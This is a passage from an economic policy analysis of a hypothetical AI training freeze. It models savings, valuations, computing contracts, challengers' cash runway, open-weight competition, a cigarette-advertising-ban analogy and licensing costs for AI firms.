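The firms in the example avoid 10 in training costs, so a firm gains from the freeze as long as its earnings before those costs stay above 5, the amount it kept during the race. It would be better off under the freeze if it earned 9, but worse off if it earned 4.

It doesn't take a very large price cut to erase the whole gain. Suppose each firm earns its 15 from sales of 40 after 25 in other costs. If prices fall by 25% while the number of customers and the costs stay the same, sales drop to 30 and earnings to 5. In practice the cost of serving a model also falls, so prices could drop much further without harming the firm. The danger is that prices fall faster than costs, which tends to happen when several sellers offer nearly the same product.

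An incumbent's gain also depends on how long the freeze lasts. Suppose its earnings before training costs are 15 in the first year, then 10, 5 and 3. Compared with racing, the firm gains 10 in the first year and 5 in the second, breaks even in the third and loses 2 in the fourth. It is 13 ahead over the four years, but it would want the freeze lifted before the fourth. An incumbent that cared only about profit would therefore tend to favour a short freeze, or one that also held back its rivals. Even a stop on all training would not fully protect prices, because the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are already close in capability.

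### What Anthropic would save

Anthropic's accounts are public because the company has filed to sell shares on the stock market. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue had been $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025 and had reached $11.6 billion by the second quarter of 2026. Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million.

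Anthropic's expenses include $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, it had an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares), which has little bearing on what a freeze would do.

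Computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the quarter, which covers serving customers as well as training. If training and related research accounted for half of that, a freeze that ended all such work would save about $5 billion a quarter, enough to turn the operating loss into a profit of more than $4 billion. If they accounted for a fifth, it would save $2 billion. If sales volume and other costs stayed the same, a 29% fall in average prices would cancel the larger saving, and a 12% fall would cancel the smaller one. Both fractions are illustrative, but they suggest that the gain could be large and that an ordinary price war could cancel it.

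Prices are already under some pressure. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, to $5.4 billion. The effect was small, but it came while Anthropic was still releasing better models, which give customers a reason to pay more. A freeze would remove that reason, but it might also remove one occasion for price cuts, since some of them came with new versions.

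### Computing that firms have already ordered

A firm saves money on training only if it can stop paying for the chips or find another use for them. During a freeze, Anthropic should be able to shed some of its most expensive computing quickly by letting many of its short-term deals run out. It attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to computing bought under these deals, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals.

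The long-term deals are a much bigger problem. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

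Of the $895 billion, $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is $17.5 billion a quarter, slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Some of this spending will replace computing that Anthropic already pays for, but the company has ordered capacity for a much larger business than it has today and needs either fast growth or more outside money to pay for it. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about two years of payments at that rate, so it would not run out of cash immediately.

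Anthropic could also move its training chips to serving users. This would help at first, because Anthropic rents expensive short-term computing and so evidently needs more capacity. But its rivals would do the same. If every lab had been using half its chips for training, a freeze would roughly double the industry's capacity to serve customers. Either prices would fall until customers used the extra capacity, or chips would stand idle. Most of the money saved on training would then go to customers through lower prices. Idle chips would also push down rents for computing, and a firm with long contracts at the old prices would have higher costs than a competitor that rented later.

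### Older models and loyal customers

A freeze would let each model earn money for longer. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month before that cost. If a better model replaces it after six months, the firm makes a profit of $3 billion. If a freeze keeps it on the market for eighteen months and prices hold, the profit is $15 billion. Even if monthly earnings fell by half after the first six months, the profit would be $9 billion. This longer earning period is probably the most dependable gain for an incumbent, because it comes from models the firm has already paid for.

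Customers would also have less reason to leave. A company that has connected its records to Claude and trained its staff to use it may still switch if a competitor is about to release something much better, but a freeze would prevent such a release. Competition would shift towards price, reliability and the software around the model, where a large incumbent can use its customer relationships and usage data. Depending on the rule, it might use that data to improve its products without training a more capable model.

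These advantages protect an incumbent's market share better than its prices. A large customer that doesn't want to switch providers can still point to a rival's equally good model and ask for a discount.

### Why higher profit could mean a lower valuation

Anthropic's valuation depends on investors expecting its profits to grow. The company was worth $965 billion in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), while its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was only about $10 billion at an annual rate. An investor who wants a 10% yearly return from a firm whose profits never grow will pay ten times its annual profit. At that multiple, Anthropic would need an annual profit of $96.5 billion to be worth $965 billion, which is more than its current annual revenue of $68 billion.

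If a permanent freeze saved Anthropic $5 billion a quarter but ended its growth, its annual profit would triple to about $30 billion. By the same rule, the company would be worth about $300 billion, less than a third of its June valuation.

A one-year freeze would reduce Anthropic's value much less. If the company made $30 billion during the freeze and then returned to its old growth path a year late, it would be worth about $905 billion, a loss of 6%. An increase of about 7% in its later profits as a result of the freeze, perhaps because a weak competitor had dropped out, would offset that loss. Shareholders could therefore reasonably support or oppose a one-year freeze.

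These deliberately simple estimates exclude tax and attribute growth only to better models. Many businesses have yet to adopt the models already on sale, so revenue would probably keep growing for some time. But a freeze might frighten investors well beyond the labs. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. If those expectations fell, labs that need outside money to pay for their computing would find it harder to raise.

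Even so, Anthropic suggested in June, days after filing confidentially to go public, that a slowdown might benefit the world. It made this conditional on other developers around the world agreeing and on the deal being enforceable. In the two-firm example, a firm keeps 15 if those conditions are met and 3 if they are not.

### Firms that live on model sales and firms that do not

OpenAI, like Anthropic, depends on selling AI, but its revenue is smaller and grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026, against about 144% for Anthropic. OpenAI therefore has less growth to lose from a freeze, which might also stop Anthropic from pulling further ahead. But OpenAI would have less revenue than Anthropic to pay for computing, and if prices fell, it could not make up the loss from other businesses.

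Google is in a different position because its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, roughly three quarters of it from advertising. Google's Gemini models earn money partly through search, cloud computing and subscriptions that include other services, so no single figure compares directly with Anthropic's revenue. Google can sell its models at little or no profit for years if that brings people to its other products. It can also put Gemini in front of people who already use its search engine, phones and email.

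A freeze might also help Google's search business, since people may search less as chatbots improve. But Google rents computing power to other AI developers, including Anthropic, and would lose some of those orders. On balance, it seems better protected than either OpenAI or Anthropic, and it is the competitor they would have most reason to fear in a price war. In the example, a firm with other income could tolerate earnings of 3 for a long time, while a firm that had to pay for its computing out of those earnings could not.

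### The 1971 ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

A ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio stopped another kind of spending race in the United States. EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban* says President Nixon signed the law in April 1970 and the ban took effect on January 2, 1971. Cigarette makers, six of which held more than 99% of the market, could still sell their existing brands and advertise them in print.

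In 1979, the political scientist Gideon Doron reported a Philip Morris executive's claim that television advertising only made smokers switch brands. If the executive was right, the advertising was much like training in the two-firm example, because each firm had to keep paying for it as long as the others did. Doron called the ban on television cigarette advertising "one of the neater examples of industry's using regulation for its own purposes". Cigarette sales rose after the ban took effect.

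#### What share prices showed

Economists have tried to measure the ban's value to the industry with event studies. They estimate how a company's share price normally moves with the stock market, then look for departures from that pattern on days with news about a law. If the price rises by 2% on a day when it would normally have stayed level, investors presumably think the news has made the company about 2% more valuable.

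*Finessing the political system* (Mitchell and Mulherin, 1988) used this method and concluded that the ban had benefited the cigarette companies, as the spending-race example would predict. But a new event study of the ban in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (Lamdin, 1999) found no such benefit.

Disagreements like this are common when a law takes a long time to pass. Investors revise their expectations at each step, so results depend heavily on which days a researcher chooses. *Settling the Smoke* (Wooster and Gallet, 2005) covered more days, examining the daily returns of five cigarette producers around 23 regulatory events between 1964 and 1971. It found significant departures from normal returns, which varied with a firm's market share and the share of its advertising budget spent on television and radio. An industry average can therefore hide gains at one firm and losses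 at another, and probably would for AI firms with very different computing contracts.

The ban also took most anti-smoking advertisements off the air, which makes any gain hard to interpret. Tremblay and Tremblay explain in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* that from 1968 to 1970, broadcasters had to air one anti-smoking advertisement for every four cigarette advertisements. If investors did welcome the ban, the loss of most of these warnings may have pleased them as much as the savings.

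#### What happened to competition

*Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) treated the ban as a natural experiment and compared several signs of competition before and after it. One was the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. It is 1 if a single firm has the whole market and about 0.17 if six firms have equal shares.

Before the ban, the concentration index was falling for both brands and firms. Afterwards it stayed level for brands and rose for firms. Small brands had been growing faster than large ones, but this stopped after the ban. Industry profit margins rose, and Eckard concluded that the ban had reduced competition. For the leading firms, the ban's effect looks much like that of a stop on all training, since they kept positions they had been losing.

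Eckard thought advertising had helped competition by giving smokers information. Doraszelski and Markovich (2007), in *Advertising dynamics and competitive advantage*, find this explanation less convincing for cigarettes, and show that a ban can also reduce competition when advertising only persuades. In their model, two firms advertise to build goodwill, which fades over time. A small firm gains less from an extra campaign than a large one. When a ban makes it more expensive to reach customers, the small firm may stop advertising while the large one continues.

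The outcome depends on the size of the market relative to the cost of advertising. When that ratio is above about 2.5 in the model's units, the firms end up with similar shares. Between 0.35 and 2.5, one firm dominates. Below 0.35, neither firm finds advertising worthwhile, and their shares are similar again. A ban works like a rise in the cost of advertising, so it can move a market from similar shares to dominance by one firm. Doraszelski and Markovich also cite evidence from the beer industry, where state restrictions on advertising raised the largest national brewer's share and reduced those of most smaller brewers.

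The evidence on pricing is more mixed. Bihari and Seldon (2006) estimated cigarette makers' market power between 1952 and 1984 and found that the ban on television and radio advertising had decreased it. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers were more likely to keep buying the same brand after the ban, but that demand also became more sensitive to price. This may help explain why market power fell even though market shares became more stable. The AI market could well develop the same way under a freeze, with customers rarely switching providers but bargaining harder on price.

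#### The savings did not last

After the 1971 advertising ban, cigarette makers soon found other ways to spend the money. Gallet's *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) describes a shift from television and radio to print. Qi's *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (2011) reports that total advertising spending fell sharply at first but passed its old level within five years. In the paper's final version, Qi's model of how the firms reacted to one another over time attributes 74% of the rebound to industry dynamics and 26% to learning.

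This is a serious problem for the idea that a freeze would make incumbents richer. If both firms in the two-firm example spend 4 of the 10 they each save on other ways of winning customers, each keeps 11. If they spend all 10, each is back to keeping 5. AI firms could use more computing on each answer, hire larger sales teams, buy exclusive data or give away subscriptions. A narrower freeze would leave more of these options open. Any extra profit that remained would be partly a windfall, which a government might tax.

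#### Where the comparison with AI fails

Gallet estimated that advertising had no significant effect on demand for cigarettes before or after the television ban, which suggests that cigarette makers gave up only a way of taking one another's customers. AI firms would also lose a way of finding new customers under a training freeze, because training makes AI more useful. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, partly because newer models could do work that older ones could not.

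Advertising was typically less than a fifth of cigarette makers' total costs, while computing and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026, although only part of that was for training. The six cigarette firms also had almost no competition from outside the group, whereas AI incumbents compete with free open-weight models and would continue to during a freeze.

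The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising also put much of its cost on television networks. Cigarette makers could stop buying airtime, while some networks reported losing up to half of their advertising revenue. In a training freeze, an AI firm with years of computing on order would have to keep paying for much of it or pay to get out of the contracts.

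## Effects on challengers and open-weight developers

Computing contracts are even riskier for a challenger, which has little revenue to pay for them. A challenger raises money by promising a model it has yet to train, and a freeze may forbid training that model while the challenger still owes most of the payments. Open-weight developers are in a different position because many earn money from something other than the model.

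### A challenger's cash during a stop

A hypothetical challenger has $1.8 billion in cash. Each month it spends $60 million on computing for training and $40 million on everything else, and takes in $10 million from customers. It loses $90 million a month, so its cash will last 20 months. It plans to spend 12 months training a frontier model, which leaves eight months to win customers before the money runs out.

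If a one-year stop on all training begins just before the challenger starts, its survival depends mostly on its computing contract:

| Training computing during the freeze | Monthly loss | Cash left after a year | How long the cash lasts once training resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The challenger can cancel it | $30 million | $1.44 billion | 16 months |
| The challenger sublets it at half price | $60 million | $1.08 billion | 12 months |
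| The challenger must pay and cannot sublet | $90 million | $720 million | 8 months |

If the challenger can cancel its contract, it finishes its model with four months of cash left, half as much as it planned. If it sublets its chips at half price, the money runs out on the day the model is ready. If it can do neither, the money runs out four months before then. It may not get even half price, since the incumbents would have spare chips to rent out at the same time.

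The challenger could ask its cloud provider for easier terms. But the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that AI developers depend on a few big cloud companies for computing. One of those is Google, which has its own frontier models and little reason to rescue a competitor.

It could also try to raise more money. Suppose investors think it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $100 billion, and so value it at $10 billion. At the 10% yearly return used above for Anthropic, a year's delay would cut that to about $9.1 billion, and a year of losses at $90 million a month would cut it further, to about $8 billion. Its value would fall by a fifth, compared with 6% for Anthropic, which would be making a profit during the freeze. Investors in young companies usually want much more than 10% a year, so the real fall would probably be larger.

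Anthropic used to be more exposed to this risk. In 2024 Amodei said that if the company could not produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company", and TIME warned that a slowdown in AI progress could frighten investors in such firms. That worry was about technical limits, which might have been permanent. Investors may be more patient with a legal freeze that has an end date and applies to every competitor.

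It is harder to predict how many researchers a challenger would lose. They often hold shares whose value depends on a model the freeze would forbid, and an incumbent can offer them cash instead. But incumbents would also need fewer people to run training, so the challenger might lose fewer researchers than if it had fallen behind without a freeze. Customers who signed up in the hope of a better model would have less reason to stay, although some would still want a second supplier.

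Challengers face poor odds even without a freeze. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from CSET at Georgetown University, argues that the AI industry seems likely to become less competitive, partly because its preference for ever bigger models favours established companies. A freeze would at least stop the leading firms from training more capable models, but whether that helps a challenger depends on whether the challenger may keep training its own.

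### Catching up to a less valuable frontier

A common ceiling on training is more likely to improve a challenger's rank than its finances. A challenger below the ceiling can continue with its plan and is more likely to reach the frontier, but reaching it is worth less once several firms have done so. If, for example, the challenger's chance of success rises from 10% to 40% while the value of success falls from $100 billion to $20 billion, the company's expected value falls from $10 billion to $8 billion. If the value of success falls only to $50 billion, the company's expected value rises to $20 billion.

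The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, observes that developers recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A challenger that reaches the ceiling after the incumbents misses this period, because several equally capable models are already available when it releases its own.

Challengers that reach the freeze's capability ceiling later than the leader spend less on training. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a challenger that arrives six months after the leader needs only about 40% of the leader's training compute. It also has longer to recover its costs, because no competitor can make its model obsolete until the ceiling rises.

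### What a challenger can do if it has to stop short

A stop on all training leaves a challenger with a model that is worse than the incumbents' and no way to improve it much. It could then buy access to an incumbent's model and sell a product built on top. Suppose it charges lawyers $100 a month for an assistant and pays the incumbent $50 of that. If the incumbent raises its price to $75, the challenger keeps $25 instead of $50. The incumbent might also launch its own legal assistant.

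Access to a model can also stop without warning. Export controls over the summer kept Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Any company that had built its product on them would have needed a substitute during that time.

An open-weight model gives the challenger some protection from the incumbent. If the challenger can run one for $15 per customer and the lawyers hardly notice the difference, the incumbent cannot charge much more than $15. The challenger may also be able to adapt the open model to legal work if the freeze allows small amounts of further training. Open-weight models therefore matter most to firms that would otherwise depend on an incumbent during a freeze.

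A former challenger may have plenty of room to specialise. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei told a conference in September that, even under a theoretical freeze, companies are using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value. This is the impression of someone who sells the technology, but most businesses could plausibly do far more with today's models. However, the challenger would compete with thousands of companies that already build specialised products and never paid for a training team or a large computing contract. It could survive, but as a different kind of company from the one its investors funded.

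### How open-weight developers earn money

An open-weight developer gives away its model weights, the part of its product that cost the most to make. It can still charge people to use the model on its own servers, but anyone else with enough chips can offer the same model, which keeps the price close to the cost of running it.

Some developers publish their smaller models and keep the best ones closed. In August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters (Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). It runs on a personal computer with a single graphics card. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, Meta had earlier declined to release the weights of Muse Spark because of safety concerns, but has now promised to open a version of it.

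Large companies that release free models often profit from a different product. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls this commoditising a complement. When one product becomes free, people buy more of the products they need to use it. Nvidia is an obvious case, since everyone who runs a free model needs chips. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that Nvidia also benefits defensively, because having many organisations train and run models may keep any one of them from growing strong enough to design its own chips and stop buying from Nvidia.

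The finances of Chinese developers are less clear. Ball attributes China's open-weight strategy partly to a national habit of aggressive exporting, and some US officials suspect that subsidies keep the models cheap. If the officials are right, a Chinese developer could survive a long time without profit, as Google could.

A freeze would most hurt an open-weight developer whose only income comes from hosting its own models, because it needs new releases to draw users away from cheaper hosts. Meta would still have its advertising income. Nvidia would lose orders for training chips but could keep selling chips for running models, at least until the industry had used up its spare capacity.

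### How much they depend on distillation

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many prompts, recording the answers and training its own model on them. This takes much less computing than learning the same skills from scratch, because the stronger model already produces good answers.

How much Chinese open-weight developers rely on distillation is disputed. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of running "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against Claude. Amodei's July 27 statement for Anthropic claims that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but cannot make them match or pass it. Critics answer that distillation is a standard technique and that Anthropic is badly placed to complain because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books, but neither reply denies that the labs distilled Claude. Axios' *OpenAI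 and Anthropic unite against open models* treats the US government's similar allegations as unproven, and no published figure shows how much of any open-weight model's ability came from distillation.

A freeze would give rivals more time to collect answers from the incumbents' models, but as with other kinds of copying, these answers would help each rival less as it caught up.

Distillation would also weaken a cap on training compute. Regulators would normally count only the operations in the new model's own training run, not those used to train the model it learned from. A developer could therefore stay below the cap and still reach a capability that would have required a run above it from scratch. Regulators could close this gap by restricting distillation, but open-model advocates warn that such rules could also apply to models whose developers had never copied anyone.

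### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Once others have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot disable their copies or force an update on them. Supporters and critics of open weights agree on this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models, acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight AI, adds that users can remove a model's built-in safeguards with further training.

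A limit on training or release can therefore affect only the developer's next model:

| Rule | Models already published | The developer's next model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on all training | Stay in use | Forbidden if it is more capable than the present one |
| Licence needed for release | Stay in use | Allowed in the lab, but needs permission before publication |
| Cap above the developer's present models | Stay in use | Allowed up to the cap |

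During a training freeze, open-weight developers and anyone who has downloaded their models can still make those models cheaper to run and improve the software around them.

A release licence is harder for open-weight developers to get because, unlike closed developers, they can't promise to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A cautious regulator would therefore have to judge in advance what strangers might do with the model after modifying it. Artzi, whose research relies on open models, can still easily imagine regulation working better with a stable group of large companies, because someone is then liable when a model breaks into a computer system. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but thinks restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

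A developer that failed to get a licence to publish a model's weights might still get one to offer the model from its own servers. It would then be a closed developer and would control its prices for the first time. That might suit a company that makes its money from selling access to models, but it would do little for one that publishes models in order to sell chips.

Of these rules, a cap above the level of current open-weight models is the best for their developers and probably the worst for incumbents. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so their developers could soon publish models about as good as any the law allowed. Customers could then get such a model for the cost of running it, and incumbents would have to compete on convenience, reliability and the products around their models.

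### If Chinese developers keep training

A freeze under American law alone would not keep new Chinese models from American customers. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* points out that foreign open models remain available regardless of how US policy affects American developers. Axios reports that US labs and policymakers fear China would take the lead in frontier AI if only the US slowed down.

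The speed of that change depends on how much the Chinese developers can do without a leader to copy. In the earlier example, the rival started 7 points behind and gained 14 points a year, half of them from copying. During an American freeze, it would draw level after a little over eight months, then gain 7 points a year on its own. It would be about two points ahead after one year, too little to measure reliably, and about nine points ahead after two years, which customers would notice. If none of its progress came from copying, it would be 7 points ahead after one year.

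Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the US without American chips, because its own chip production is limited. That is a good reason to expect China to stay behind while American firms keep improving their models. It is a weaker reason under a freeze, because Chinese developers could match the frozen models with less computing power each year as their methods improved. Export controls would then mostly limit how far Chinese developers could get beyond those models. The controls might also become harder to enforce, because a freeze would leave many American chips idle and their owners looking for buyers.

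#### When incumbents lose from the freeze

In the two-firm example, an incumbent kept 5 a year while racing and 15 when everyone stopped. If developers outside the freeze take 20% of its remaining earnings each year, it keeps 12 in the first year, 9.6 in the second and a little under 5 in the fifth, which is the first year it earns less than it would have by racing. If they take 40% a year, its earnings fall below 5 in the third year, and by the end of the fourth it has earned less in total than it would have without a freeze.

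It is uncertain how many customers would switch, but there is good evidence that some organisations depend on open-weight models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the professional uses of open-weight models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg writes in his essay *The Future is for Everyone* that Hugging Face used open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident.

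These are mostly jobs for which a user wants to control or modify the model, so they don't show that ordinary business customers would leave Claude or ChatGPT. In July, large companies were still paying Anthropic's premium prices despite complaints about cost, but they were paying for models that were better than the free ones and kept improving. *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that free models are little threat if customers keep paying for the frontier, and that if customers switch, it is because they don't think the extra quality is worth the price. Under a freeze that left Chinese developers out, the frozen models' lead in quality would shrink every month, and the Chinese models could overtake them.

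The same article responds to Ball's argument that free models could destroy the incentive to invest in frontier training. That argument would be much weaker during a freeze, since the law would already forbid the investment. It would apply again when the freeze ended, because incumbents that had lost customers to free models would have less money to resume training.

#### Banning the foreign models

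The US could try to protect its firms by banning American companies from using Chinese models, which some officials were reportedly considering in July. The ban would be hard to enforce against companies that ran downloaded models on their own computers, and it would not cover customers in other countries. Ball notes that the companies building AI data centres are counting on a worldwide market for American AI services. A freeze would let Chinese developers compete for customers abroad with steadily better models.

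Amodei opposes such a ban, and accepts that it "would protect US AI companies from competition". The ban and an American freeze together would raise incumbents' domestic profits more than either measure alone, because customers could not switch to better new models or free foreign ones.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

The idea of banning open-weight AI arose after the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release also prompted the industry's campaign to defend open weights. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter as part of that campaign on July 24. It had more than 270 signatories by August 3, according to Scott's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*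 (2026).

The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, keep customers from being locked in to one provider and create competition among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as model developers. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defend distillation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found this the one surprising part of the letter. OpenAI signed the letter, although it has itself warned against distillation. Google also signed, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had not.

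Three days after the letter appeared, Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and its preference for handling distillation through targeted legal and commercial rules. He proposes tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

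The signatories and Amodei disagree mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories think it does, because more people can find and fix weaknesses. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence took years. Amodei would make the release of an open model depend on tests rather than ban open models outright, but a strict test could in effect ban the most capable ones.

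Zuckerberg is closer to the signatories. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He concludes that safety comes from spreading powerful AI widely. He also opposes a coordinated slowdown, arguing in the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. He gives Meta's delay of its Muse agent as an example. But Meta also withheld Muse Spark's weights over safety, so its practice has been closer to Amodei's case-by-case approach than his essay might suggest.

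Every party to this dispute has something to gain. TechCentral.ie expects flexible American rules on open models to give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia wants many buyers for its chips, academics need models they can study, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. These interests don't show that any party is wrong, but they are a reason to judge each argument separately from who makes it.

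#### Does a freeze require limits on open weights?

A government could stop frontier training without restricting open weights. The training rule would apply to companies with enough computing power to advance the frontier, and publishing an existing model does not advance it. OpenAI supported both the open-weights letter and the call to prepare for pacing, and Scott observes that the two letters "address different levels of the industry". This combination would be good for competition because the published models would limit what incumbents could charge during the freeze.

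Open-weight developers' position becomes less secure as their models approach the frontier. If a developer publishes a model at the freeze's limit, anyone with enough chips can continue training it without repeating the work that produced it. Regulators would then have to monitor everyone with a large computing cluster, not just a handful of labs. As long as they could do that, they could enforce the freeze without restricting publication. Otherwise, they would face pressure to keep the strongest models closed, which would remove the competition that incumbents have most reason to fear.

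## How licensing requirements affect entry by new firms

If a government lets some firms train during a freeze, or ends the freeze in stages, someone has to decide which firms may go ahead. That amounts to licensing, which requires firms to get official permission before they train or release certain models. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would require such permission once its pause ended.

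The effect on new firms depends heavily on what requires a licence. If firms need one only to exceed a common ceiling, incumbents will need one first, and a challenger can work below the ceiling for months or years without one. If every large training run requires a licence, a challenger has to satisfy the regulator before it has a frontier model to sell.

### What each step costs an applicant

A licensing system starts with a threshold that determines who must apply. Checking it takes little work, but a developer near the threshold may not know whether it must apply. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold for "systemic risk", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. If the Commission disagrees, the extra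 duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a developer that waited for the decision before preparing could already be in breach.

Applying for a license is mostly paperwork. California and New York do not license models, but both states' laws require large developers to publish a safety framework on ten topics, such as how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. A start-up would have to write its framework from scratch, which might take its lawyers and safety staff several months. Incumbents have a head start because, as the California legislature noted in the statute (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025), the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily.

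Testing is likely to be the most expensive requirement. Evaluators might test whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and these tests take rare expertise and a lot of computing. Few organisations can do them well, so applicants may have to queue. If ten models need testing and two evaluators each take six weeks per model, the last applicant waits 30 weeks for a result.

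Applicants may not know what standard they must meet to get a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a regulatory proposal from OpenAI for leaving measurement methods, thresholds and assessment bodies mostly for policymakers to work out, even though the proposal described in detail how federal law should override state law.

Regulators' decisions can be hard to predict, even for an incumbent. When US export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline in June 2026, the government cited a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic could still sell its older models, but a start-up with a single model would have had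 nothing to sell.

A licensed firm has continuing duties, which may resemble those in New York's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) lists a yearly update of the safety framework, a summary every three months of the risks from internal use, and a report of any critical safety incident within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for incident reports (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). A firm that meets the shorter deadline will usually meet the longer one too, so a second state's rules need not double the work. But even a firm with few sales needs people who can do this work.

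### The fee, the wait and the risk of refusal

Suppose a licence costs every firm $50 million a year. That would be about 0.07% of annual revenue for an incumbent with revenue of $68 billion, Anthropic's annualised rate in the third quarter of 2026, and 50% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million.

During a 90-day wait for a licensing decision, the incumbent takes in almost $17 billion from its current models, while the start-up uses up cash. The challenger in the previous section had $1.8 billion, lost $90 million a month and had eight months to win customers after training its model. The licence raises its monthly loss to about $94 million, which leaves it about seven months, and the wait reduces that to four.

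The wait costs this challenger about $283 million, more than five times the yearly cost of the licence. A regulator would therefore help new firms more by halving the wait than by paying a year of their compliance costs. The challenger may also have to charge much less than it planned. If the cost of a given level of capability falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, it falls by almost half in 90 days.

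The risk of being refused a licence could hurt a start-up more than the cost of compliance. If investors value a start-up at $10 billion and then learn there is a 20% chance that the regulator will turn it down and leave it worthless, its value falls to $8 billion. The lost $2 billion would pay for 40 years of compliance. An incumbent that fails to get a licence for its next model can usually keep selling its existing one.

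These figures are invented, and a 90-day wait might hardly affect a start-up with a rich backer. But the figures suggest that debates about the cost of compliance may focus on the smallest of the three burdens.

### Raising rivals' costs

An incumbent can profit from a rule that costs it money. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm that tries to drive out a competitor by cutting prices has to lose money first and hope to recover it later. If the firm can make the competitor's costs rise instead, it gains as soon as the competitor charges more or produces less, even if the competitor survives. This works even when the firm's own costs go up, as long as

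rise in price × quantity sold > rise in the firm's own costs.

An incumbent with annual sales of $68 billion would recover the $50 million cost of a licence if weaker competition let it raise prices by about 0.07% without losing customers. If a new competitor would have forced it to cut prices by 1%, keeping that competitor out is worth $680 million a year, more than 13 times the cost of the licence. The incumbent would gain this even if it had opposed the licensing rule.

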